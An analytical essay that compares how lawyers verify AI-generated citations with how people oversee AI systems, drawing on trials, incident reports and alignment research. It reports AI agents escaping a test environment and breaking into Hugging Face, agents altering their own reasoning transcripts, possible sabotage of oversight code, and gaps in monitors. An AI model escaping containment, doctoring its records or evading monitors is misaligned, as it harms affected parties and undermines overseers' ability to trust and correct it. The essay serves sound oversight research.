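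Other studies suggest that professionals don't always follow AI advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* recounts a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors diagnosed written cases. Those with access to a language model scored 76 percent and those without it scored 74 percent. Access helped little even though the model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. In a trial with real patients, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes written by specialists with and without a chatbot's help and found no detectable difference. This is evidence that the specialists did not simply copy the chatbot, but it doesn't show whether they checked what it told them or mostly ignored it.

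Professionals accept too many wrong answers from machines in some settings and reject too many right ones in others. A rule that only requires more skepticism could lead them to reject even more right answers.

### Whether people lose the skill they need for checking

A person who checks an AI's work has to be able to recognize a mistake. If using AI weakens that ability, checking may get worse over time even if people put in the same effort.

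The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopies, in which doctors use a camera to look for adenomas, bowel growths that can become cancer. A standard measure of quality is the share of examinations in which doctors find at least one adenoma. The Hospitalist describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish centers that introduced AI for spotting adenomas in late 2021. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after.

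The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors' tumor detection skills, study finds* reports that doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations before and 145 of 648 after. At the old rate, they would have found adenomas in about 184 of those 648 patients, 39 more than they did. All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

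The study was retrospective and did not randomly choose which doctors became used to AI. The centers did randomly assign later examinations to AI or no AI, but the key comparison is between patients from different months, who may have differed in ways that affected the result. Exposure to AI still predicted lower detection in a statistical model that included age and sex, but the model could not rule out effects from changes in workload or in the kind of patient doctors referred. With only 19 doctors, a few bad months for some of them could also have changed the result considerably. HMP Global Learning Network's *AI Exposure May Reduce Polyp Detection Skills* gives a confidence interval for the fall of 1.6 to 10.5 points, so the true effect could be quite small.

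Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over 2,000 procedures. The doctors may have looked less carefully because they had come to expect help, which is closer to what the researchers suggest. If so, the effect might disappear soon after the AI was removed. Yuichi Mori, one of the researchers, said in Scientific American that more studies were needed to confirm the effect and that this kind of loss had no established remedy.

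The one good short-term experiment in law found no loss in legal reasoning from using AI. Bednar, Cleveland, Erbsen and Schwarcz gave about 100 Minnesota law students five sources on restrictions that stay attached to personal property when it changes hands, an obscure subject. Half could use Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to help summarize the rule. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* explains that all the students then worked without AI, answering questions and spending up to an hour applying the rule to a client's problem.

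The students who had used AI did better on the client's problem, although the researchers had expected them to do worse, thinking they would have worked through the sources less thoroughly. Their earlier summaries had also been 50 to 70 percent better, according to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*. The advantage on the client's problem disappeared once the researchers took the quality of the summaries into account, so the students probably did better because they had started with a clearer statement of the rule.

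But the experiment lasted about three hours, and the AI group had instructions to read the sources, check the output and ask follow-up questions. It shows what can happen when people use AI carefully. In the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, Schwarcz said he still considers the long-term effect on skills a major risk and that there is no data either way.

Other short experiments have had different results. In Bloomberg Law's *University of Texas Law Alters AI Policy to Stop Skills Loss* (2026), Julian Nyarko of Stanford said a Cornell study found that students who used AI on one task did worse on later ones and gave up sooner. How people use the AI may explain the difference, but nobody has yet followed junior lawyers for several years to find out.

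### What might make people check

Adding links to sources is the most common remedy, but links alone can backfire, perhaps by reassuring people who don't open them. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people became more confident in their answers when the AI supplied sources. Those who verified the sources became better at judging when to rely on the AI, though they still relied on it too much.

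A chatbot that cites sources more often is not necessarily more accurate. In tests reported in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), GPT-5 cited a source in 97.8 percent of its answers and was right 85.0 percent of the time, while Gemini 3 Pro cited sources in 84.7 percent of its answers and was right 93.7 percent of the time.

Whether people catch an AI's mistakes seems to depend on the form of the evidence it gives them. Worledge and colleagues designed their assistant around earlier findings that people accepted more wrong recommendations when given free-form explanations, and fewer when given evidence they could verify. A reader can spot a problem in a few seconds by looking at an exact quotation highlighted on its original page, while an explanation is more fluent text to agree with. Their trial did not include a version of the assistant without quotations,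 so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the quotations.

An AI's stated uncertainty should help people decide which answers to check, but only if the AI is less confident when it is more likely to be wrong. Williams points to research in which language models' confidence did not track their accuracy on legal questions. That research tested older models, but a lawyer would still need evidence that the current model's confidence tracks its accuracy before skipping checks on the answers it marked as certain.

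Training did not fully protect the doctors in Pakistan, who had all taken a 20-hour course and still did worse with flawed advice. The study had no untrained group for comparison, so we can't tell whether the course reduced the damage. Knowledge of the subject may matter more than knowledge of AI. Schwarcz, Das and colleagues (2026) argue that lawyers, especially junior ones, struggle to evaluate AI answers to complex or unfamiliar questions because they don't understand the answers deeply enough. The mammogram results fit this argument, since the most experienced radiologists were best at resisting bad advice.

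Time pressure probably makes people check AI output less carefully. In the last part of the Minnesota experiment, every student had 20 minutes to improve the client memo with AI. Weak memos tended to get better, but some of the strongest got worse. Schwarcz suspects that tired students didn't notice when the AI replaced careful wording with something vaguer, though he called this speculation. If he is right, making lawyers wait before they can accept an AI's edits might help. None of these trials tested a delay, though, and a tired lawyer could wait it out without checking the edits.

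The students in that experiment made the mistake despite a financial incentive to do well. Lawyers have stronger incentives, since they sign their filings and judges can punish them. California's bar has proposed a rule requiring lawyers to verify that authorities exist and are accurate, and Texas has proposed making every signer vouch for citations, quotations and holdings. But holding people responsible works only if they know what to do differently. Williams describes *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, in which one of a firm's lawyers filed hallucinations even though its written policy required independent verification of AI output. The policy did not tell the lawyer how much verification that tool and task needed.

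Fear of sanctions may still have reduced bad filings. Charlotin's count of hallucination cases fell during 2026, although he mostly credits better models. A trial could separate the effect of accountability from that of better models by telling only a randomly chosen group of lawyers that someone would audit their citations.

### What it costs to check every citation

Lawyers may also skip checks because checking can use up the time AI saves. In Choi and colleagues' trial, GPT-4 saved about 29 minutes on a client memo.

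Suppose a lawyer saves 29 minutes on a similar memo that cites eight cases. Let c be the number of minutes it takes to check one citation, and e the share of citations that turn out to be bad. Finding a replacement for each bad one takes another 20 minutes. The number of citations and the repair time are assumptions, not measurements. The time left over is

29 − 8c − (8 × 20 × e)

minutes. Setting this to zero gives the error rate at which checks and repairs cancel the whole saving:

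e = (29 − 8c) ÷ 160

| Minutes to check each citation | Time saved if every citation is good | Error rate that cancels the saving |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 minutes | 13% |
| 2 | 13 minutes | 8% |
| 3 | 5 minutes | 3% |
| 4 | None; the lawyer loses 3 minutes | No error rate is low enough |

A lawyer may be able to confirm that a case exists in a minute, but will often need more than four minutes to read enough of the opinion to see whether it supports the sentence citing it, and then run a citator.

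A more accurate AI leaves the lawyer fewer errors to fix, but a lawyer who checks everything still has to do all eight checks, and each takes as much work as before. Williams calls this the "verification-value paradox", a term from earlier legal scholarship. *CanLegalRAGBench* (2026) uses the term "verification debt" for quick answers whose benefit is lost to slow manual checking.

The table depends heavily on the estimated saving of 29 minutes, which is uncertain. The trial's confidence interval ran from 5 to 53 minutes, and at 5 minutes even the quickest check of all eight citations would take longer than the time saved. Newer tools may save much more. LawNext reports that Vincent AI cut the time for one task by as much as 37 percent. On a 244-minute memo, that would save 90 minutes, enough to spend 11 minutes checking each citation. The calculation also treats all checking as extra work.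 A lawyer who found the eight cases without AI would already have read them, but would still have to run the citator.

### Checking fewer citations, or having a program check them

One reply is that lawyers don't need to check everything. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 allows less verification when earlier testing gives a lawyer a reasonable basis for relying on a tool. A firm could check a random sample of citations from many documents and use the result to decide how much to trust the tool.

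If it checked 300 citations and found no errors, it could be about 95 percent confident that the true error rate was below 1 percent. But at a rate of exactly 1 percent, the chance that a memo with eight citations contains at least one bad one is

1 − 0.99⁸ ≈ 0.08

or about one memo in thirteen. That may be fine for an internal memo and too many for court filings. Sampling within a single document is worse still. A lawyer who picks two of eight citations at random has only a 25 percent chance of finding the one that is fake. The 300 checks also become less informative when the company updates the model or the firm starts using it for a different kind of work.

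Automated checking is more promising for individual documents. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) argues that a program can save review time if it clearly separates easy citations from ones that need a lawyer's judgment. Suppose a full check takes five minutes per citation. Checking eight citations would take 40 minutes and cancel the time saved. If the program settles six, the lawyer spends 10 minutes on the other two and still saves 19 minutes.

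The saving is worthwhile only if the program rarely clears a bad citation. If 3 percent of the AI's citations were bad and the program caught nine out of ten of those, about 0.3 percent of all citations would be bad and go unnoticed. A lawyer who checked nothing else would then miss a bad citation in roughly one memo in forty. Researchers have only recently begun to measure how often such programs are wrong. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), which argues for automated verification, reports that no earlier benchmark had tested how well AI systems verify legal citations.

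Better-designed tools can also make each human check faster. The law students reviewing default judgments finished faster with AI, even counting any time they spent checking, because they could usually confirm a quoted date or amount more quickly than they could find it. Developers could make case law easier to check in a similar way by showing the exact paragraph beside the sentence it is supposed to support, along with any later decision that limits it.

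None of these methods will find a case that the AI left out, and Williams argues that no review of the output could, even in principle. A full second search might, but it would use up much of the time the AI saved. A New York judge has already identified failure to follow controlling appellate decisions as a major problem in AI-generated filings.

*Who Checks the Citations?* warns that cheaper drafting will probably lead to more filings, so the total burden of checking citations could grow even if each filing contains fewer errors. Opposing lawyers may have to do some of that checking. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeals court refused to make a lawyer who had filed fabricated citations pay the opposing lawyers, partly because the opposing lawyers had not alerted the court to the fabrications.

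## What the history predicts about human oversight of AI

Lawyers who doubt an AI's citation can usually open the case and check. The companies that build AI systems also depend on people checking the output, but those people often have much less to check it against. Much of alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend, relies on somebody noticing when a system's work is wrong.

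This begins in training. Developers show people two answers to the same question and ask which is better. They use these choices to build a program that predicts what people prefer, then adjust the language model to score well with that program. If the raters can't tell a good answer from a convincing bad one, the training may reward the bad one.

Developers also have to review code and research that AI has written. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has warned that AI research assistants could sabotage later systems, for example by putting subtle bugs into the software that oversees them. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, tested four frontier models as coding assistants in an AI lab and found no confirmed sabotage of safety research. The models included a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, which is now about a year old.

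Someone must also judge the evidence that a system is safe. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* describes three parts of this work: auditing models before release, monitoring them in use, and investigating incidents. Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight, which AISI's *Benchmark Design and Evaluation* defines as assessing AI on tasks where expertise, cost or time limits what people can evaluate.

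The routines for all this, or oversight habits, are still new. The history of legal research suggests five ways they might develop:

| Pattern in legal research | Example | Prediction for AI oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Sources that were easy to find gained authority | Irish judges cited decisions over 20 percent more often once Wikipedia had articles on them | Reviewers will give the most weight to whatever evidence is easiest to read |
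| Users overrated how complete a search was | The STAIRS lawyers wanted 75 percent of the relevant documents and approved searches that found 20 percent on average | Reviewers who have found many faults will think that few remain |
| Checking shrank to consulting another tool | A lawyer could look at a colored flag instead of reading the later opinions | People will read a second AI's verdict instead of the first AI's work |
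| Rules came after habits had formed | Rule 32.1 let lawyers cite unpublished federal opinions 33 years after LEXIS opened | Requirements will follow accidents or existing practice |
| Users stopped noticing a tool's categories | Researchers counted cases under West's key numbers as if only judges could change the totals | Reviewers will look for the kinds of failure that existing tests measure |

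These patterns come from one profession, and patterns are easy to find in two centuries of history after the fact. They are worth taking seriously only if we can draw predictions from them that could turn out wrong.

### Relying on the evidence that is easiest to get

In July 2026, AI agents in a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) points out that the investigators worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' own written reasoning, plus a message board the agents had used. METR's 91-page report never mentions interpretability, the study of what a model computes internally.

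This fits the prediction, but the investigators had little choice, because they couldn't query the main model and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either. They also didn't assume the transcripts were accurate. METR found that agents had altered parts of roughly 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated, all on a small scale, and wrote that it might have missed more skillful alterations.

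Easily available evidence may also direct a reviewer's attention, which is a less obvious effect. A feasibility study in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) suggested that a detailed AI critique can cover a lot of evidence and also influence which issues human supervisors focus on. West's headnotes probably influenced lawyers' attention in a similar way.

Benchmark scores are the easiest evidence about a model to get, because a computer can often do the grading, but some people look for evidence that is harder to get. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave models tasks its own staff do, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results by hand as it would grade an employee's. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models in the November round met the employee standard.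 GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores, but Astra scored 17 points lower than Fable on the real work.

Researchers could test the prediction much as the Wikipedia study tested judges. They would give safety reviewers a set of transcripts and an AI-written summary that includes a random half of the findings in them. If the findings in the summary influenced the reviewers' decisions no more than the others did, the prediction would be wrong.

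### Thinking that few faults remain

There is little direct evidence on whether AI reviewers share the overconfidence of the STAIRS lawyers. Specialists often admit how much they don't know. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) acknowledges that many monitoring techniques are new and that their efficacy and limits are "poorly understood", and METR was just as open about what it might have missed in the transcripts. But the people who write these warnings don't always decide whether to release a model, and a warning deep in a long report may not change how safe the decision-maker feels.

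Measuring the overconfidence would require an estimate of how many faults the reviewers had missed. A cheap method is to have two teams review the same system separately and compare their lists:

total faults ≈ faults found by team A × faults found by team B ÷ faults found by both

If one team finds 20 faults, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30. The teams have found 25 different faults between them, so about five remain. This assumes the teams make unrelated mistakes. If both use the same AI tool, they will probably overlook the same faults, and the estimate will be too low.

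Planting known faults is more reliable. In *EduPanel* (2026), twelve experts from universities in Taiwan scored teaching videos, first without help and then with an AI's scores. The researchers had replaced 26 of the AI's scores with wrong ones that a rater could disprove by watching the video. They told the experts to "verify, don't copy" but didn't tell them about the replacements. They compared these with 80 correct scores, so about a quarter of the scores under study were wrong. Errors may be much rarer in real use, which would make it harder to stay alert.

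A safety team could plant faults in AI-written code in the same way and ask reviewers what share of the faults they think they found. If the reviewers' estimates were usually close to the actual share, the lesson of the STAIRS study would not apply to reviewing AI-written code.

### Asking a second AI

The prediction about consulting another tool has largely come true. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) calls it typical to have one frontier AI agent monitor another by reviewing its actions and written reasoning. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (2026), monika_j and Hobbhahn describe AI monitors as the main oversight of agents that developers use internally. Developers often build these monitors from their own internal models. Both writers want independent evaluators to work inside AI companies and are piloting this with OpenAI, so they have some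 interest in pointing out a gap, but AISI's description is similar.

People can't read everything that thousands of agents write, so some use of AI monitors is reasonable, but it matters how much independent checking remains. If a monitor misses 10 percent of harmful actions, and a person reading the actions it cleared misses 20 percent of the harmful ones, 2 percent of harmful actions get past both. If the person reads only what the monitor flags, 10 percent get through. Adding a second monitor built from the same model may barely reduce that figure, because it may miss the same actions. Hong also found that models preferred their own output to better human work, which would make them worse reviewers.

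Monitors that read an agent's written reasoning have a further problem, because frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, as AISI reported in December 2026. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a shift at Anthropic, partly for this reason, towards monitors that inspect a model's internal activity directly. Some of the tools behind these monitors translate that activity into text.

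*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) explains how such a translation can work. A running model's internal state at any moment is a long list of numbers. One copy of the model turns the list into a short description in English, and another copy tries to rebuild the numbers from the description alone. The researchers train the two together, rewarding them when the rebuilt list is close to the original. A description that leaves out important information will usually lead to a poor reconstruction, so the descriptions should become more informative with training.

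The description is a bit like a headnote, since it summarizes something the reader won't examine. A lawyer who distrusts a headnote can read the opinion, but nobody can check the description by reading the list of numbers it summarizes. The training also doesn't directly reward descriptions for being faithful. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore used independent methods to check the tool's findings in an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, including cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

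Developers could publish how often people read the full record of actions that a monitor has cleared. If that rate held steady or rose as monitors improved, the prediction that people will check less would be wrong.

### Adding controls after an accident

OpenAI's own report on the Hugging Face break-in, which Henry quotes, concludes that the monitoring OpenAI now uses, which was not running at the time, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. AISI also added real-time monitoring after agents in one of its own cyber tests acted against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that it first paused its riskiest cyber tests, then added the monitoring and tighter controls on internet access.

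These examples fit the prediction, but reported incidents would tend to fit it, because organizations that already had good controls may have had no incident to report. The examples also concern organizations' own practices rather than law. AISI reported its incident in August and had made the changes by October 1, while courts took decades to write down what they expected of lawyers who had a citator.

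A formal rule can also fail to improve anything. *READY or Not* (2026) cites research on how mandatory human oversight can give false assurance when reviewers cannot do the checking. Something similar has already happened in law, where Richard Rollo filed a brief that misdescribed real cases even though his firm had a written review policy.

The prediction would be wrong if governments or developers set a measurable standard for a new kind of agent before anyone came to depend on it. For example, they could keep the agent out of use until a monitor catches a required share of planted violations.

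### Looking only for failures that have names

The last prediction is the weakest, because the claim that West's headings shaped legal thought is mostly inference. AI safety has categories that could play a similar role. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents propose training methods to reduce ten alignment failures, and the best methods worked. The researchers chose this approach because public benchmarks already measure many failures, such as deception and sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. The choice is sensible, but agents that work to improve benchmark scores have no reason to fix a failure that no benchmark measures.

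Still, researchers don't necessarily forget about the other failures. The same Anthropic fellowship program also produced a test of the quality of safety research proposals, which is much harder to score. Tools that describe a model's internal activity in ordinary English may also be less restrictive than the digest, because their descriptions aren't limited to a fixed list of topics.

Researchers could settle part of this with a simple experiment. They would plant an unusual fault in a system, then give half the reviewers a standard checklist that omits it and the other half a blank page. If both groups found the fault equally often, the checklist would not be limiting what reviewers notice.

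### Pointing to a text or composing an answer

The analogy between legal research and AI oversight is limited because digests and citators pointed lawyers to texts that anyone could read, while an AI assistant writes the conclusion itself. Studies in which AI helped human evaluators suggest that this difference matters.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports experiments in which people judged whether sentences were factually correct, with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. When they saw the AI's verdict with its evidence and reasoning, or with its stated confidence, they tended to follow it too often. When they saw only the evidence or only search results, the AI's mistakes did not lower their accuracy. Search results work much like older research tools, because the reader still has to reach a conclusion.

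But when the AI was right, neither search results alone nor a debate helped raters. The researchers suggest that raters may have ignored both. None of the methods got raters to accept every correct verdict. So hiding the verdict protects people from the AI's mistakes but can also deprive them of its good judgment, and a developer has to decide which loss is worse.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 questions on which the AI had low confidence, where a sensible system would ask a person. The AI was right on 46 of them and wrong on 76. A form of help that exposed people to the AI's answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the questions the AI got right and by 5.3 points on those it got wrong, though the smaller gain could easily be chance.

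The AI's mistakes apparently did not make people less accurate, but people who saw its output adopted its wrong answers "more often than not". Many would probably have got those questions wrong without help, because the questions were hard. This is still a problem because the system sent questions to people for a human opinion when the AI's confidence was low, and they often returned the AI's own answer.

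### When no text settles the question

With enough work, a lawyer can find out whether a case is still good law. Berring noticed how unusual this was. Many fields have no such way to check, including alignment research, where nobody can look up whether a safety experiment is worth running.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well experienced AI safety researchers agree about such questions. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote research proposals, and four researchers scored each group of proposals from 1 to 5. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before discussion, each pair's preferences matched those of the people in the other pair 53 percent of the time, barely above the 50 percent expected from guessing.

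Agreement rose to 68 percent after discussion, counting only judgments that researchers held with strong confidence. Some of the original disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others came from misreading a proposal. Discussion can correct a misreading, but the two figures don't show how much of the increase came from discussion and how much from excluding less confident judgments.

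For the final test in *TASTE*, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals with clearly different scores. They estimated that a human researcher would agree with the preferred choice 77 percent of the time. The best AI model in August 2026, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 percent of the time, with a margin of roughly ten points either way. So a developer would have had little reason to hand this kind of judgment to AI. But the human figure applies to pairs the team selected for being clear, and researchers may disagree more about ordinary research decisions. A commenter on the paper's forum version also objected that neither side had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

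Checking completed research can be just as difficult. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra had to test other models. Astra set the limit on their output so low that 22 percent of the runs could not return an answer, then treated these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Like the case Rollo cited for a statement it did not contain, the failures were real but did not support the conclusion. A reviewer who confirmed every number could still miss the mistake by not asking why the runs had failed.

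Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met an average of 65 percent of Epoch's requirements in that October test. Hong and colleagues warn that this still counts as failing the task, because a person has to find and fix each mistake. They add that basic charts no longer need so much attention. Fable 5.1 could make an acceptable one on the first try most of the time, so Epoch dropped that task from the test and now partly automates it.

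### When the AI is better than its checker

Lawyers could judge the work of West's editors because they had similar training. A person reviewing a strong AI system may know less about the subject than the system does, and research reviewed in *READY or Not* finds that a person and an AI together don't reliably do better than the better of the two working alone.

Weaker checkers can still be useful. The law students in the default judgment trial caught most of the AI assistant's mistakes, although Worledge and colleagues found that students without help were less accurate than the assistant on every requirement. But the assistant quoted the relevant lines of the file, which made its answers easier to check. Checking will be harder where the AI can't point to such simple evidence, as in much of the work that safety researchers most want to hand over.

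A model can also learn what its reviewers approve of. A common way to turn raters' choices into training scores uses this formula, where a and b are the scores of answers A and B:

chance that a rater prefers A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a − b))

Suppose answer A is wrong but convincing, answer B is right but hesitant, and raters choose A 60 percent of the time. The scores that fit these choices best differ by

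a − b = ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4) ≈ 0.41

A gets the higher score, so training pushes the model towards convincing wrong answers. If better checking lowers the share of raters who choose A to 40 percent, the difference becomes −0.41 and training pushes the model away from them. A fairly small improvement in checking can therefore reverse what the model learns. Real training combines many comparisons, so one bad group of ratings may not have as clear an effect. But people in the study of low-confidence questions adopted the AI's wrong answers more than half the time, and in this example a majority choosing the wrong answer is enough to push training towards it.

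The closest parallel in legal research is a ranked search that uses records of earlier customers' behavior. It could move a popular case up the list but could not rewrite the opinion to make it more persuasive.

### A tool that changes every few months

Lawyers had time to get used to their tools. Someone who learned the letter codes in Shepard's could use that knowledge for an entire career. People who review AI output may have only a few months to learn a model's typical mistakes before a new model replaces it.

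In Epoch's tests, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied in October, but by November their successors were 17 points apart, with GPT-6.2 Astra still at 65 percent. If the tasks in the two rounds were comparable, a reviewer who had learned in October how much to trust each company's model had to relearn it a few weeks later.

This weakens any forecast based on how long lawyers took to change. It may also worsen some of the predicted problems, because a busy reviewer who can't keep up with the models has another reason to rely on a monitor.

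### What lawyers got right

The history also supports a more optimistic view, because lawyers built a checking routine that lasted. Shepardizing survived the move from gummed slips to bound volumes and then to computers. Despite its gaps, it caught overruled cases that lawyers would otherwise have missed.

It helped that the task took little effort and had a clear end. A senior lawyer could ask a junior one whether it was done and expect a yes or no. "Review the AI's output" is a much vaguer instruction. "Open every source and mark the sentence that supports the claim" would be closer to what worked.

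Some research on AI-assisted work supports this optimism. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) reports that human oversight makes AI-assisted social science reliable. Three experts graded 280 runs without knowing which setup had produced them. In the human-controlled setup, the researchers counted a run as a success if the person in charge stopped the study after finding a design flaw. This is a fair measure of whether bad work gets out, but a very strict supervisor could score well while also stopping many good studies. A developer would therefore want to know how much sound work survived.

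Lawyers also had opponents who checked their work. The airline's lawyers in *Mata* wanted to win and could look up every citation, so they discovered that the cases were missing. An AI company's own staff have less reason to embarrass their employer, and outsiders rarely see the transcripts. The evaluators that monika_j and Hobbhahn want to place inside companies could partly fill the opponent's role. They would test specific claims, such as that monitors cover every internal use of AI and would detect a rogue agent. To be as effective as an opposing lawyer, the evaluators would need to see the actions that the monitors had cleared and be free to publish what they found.
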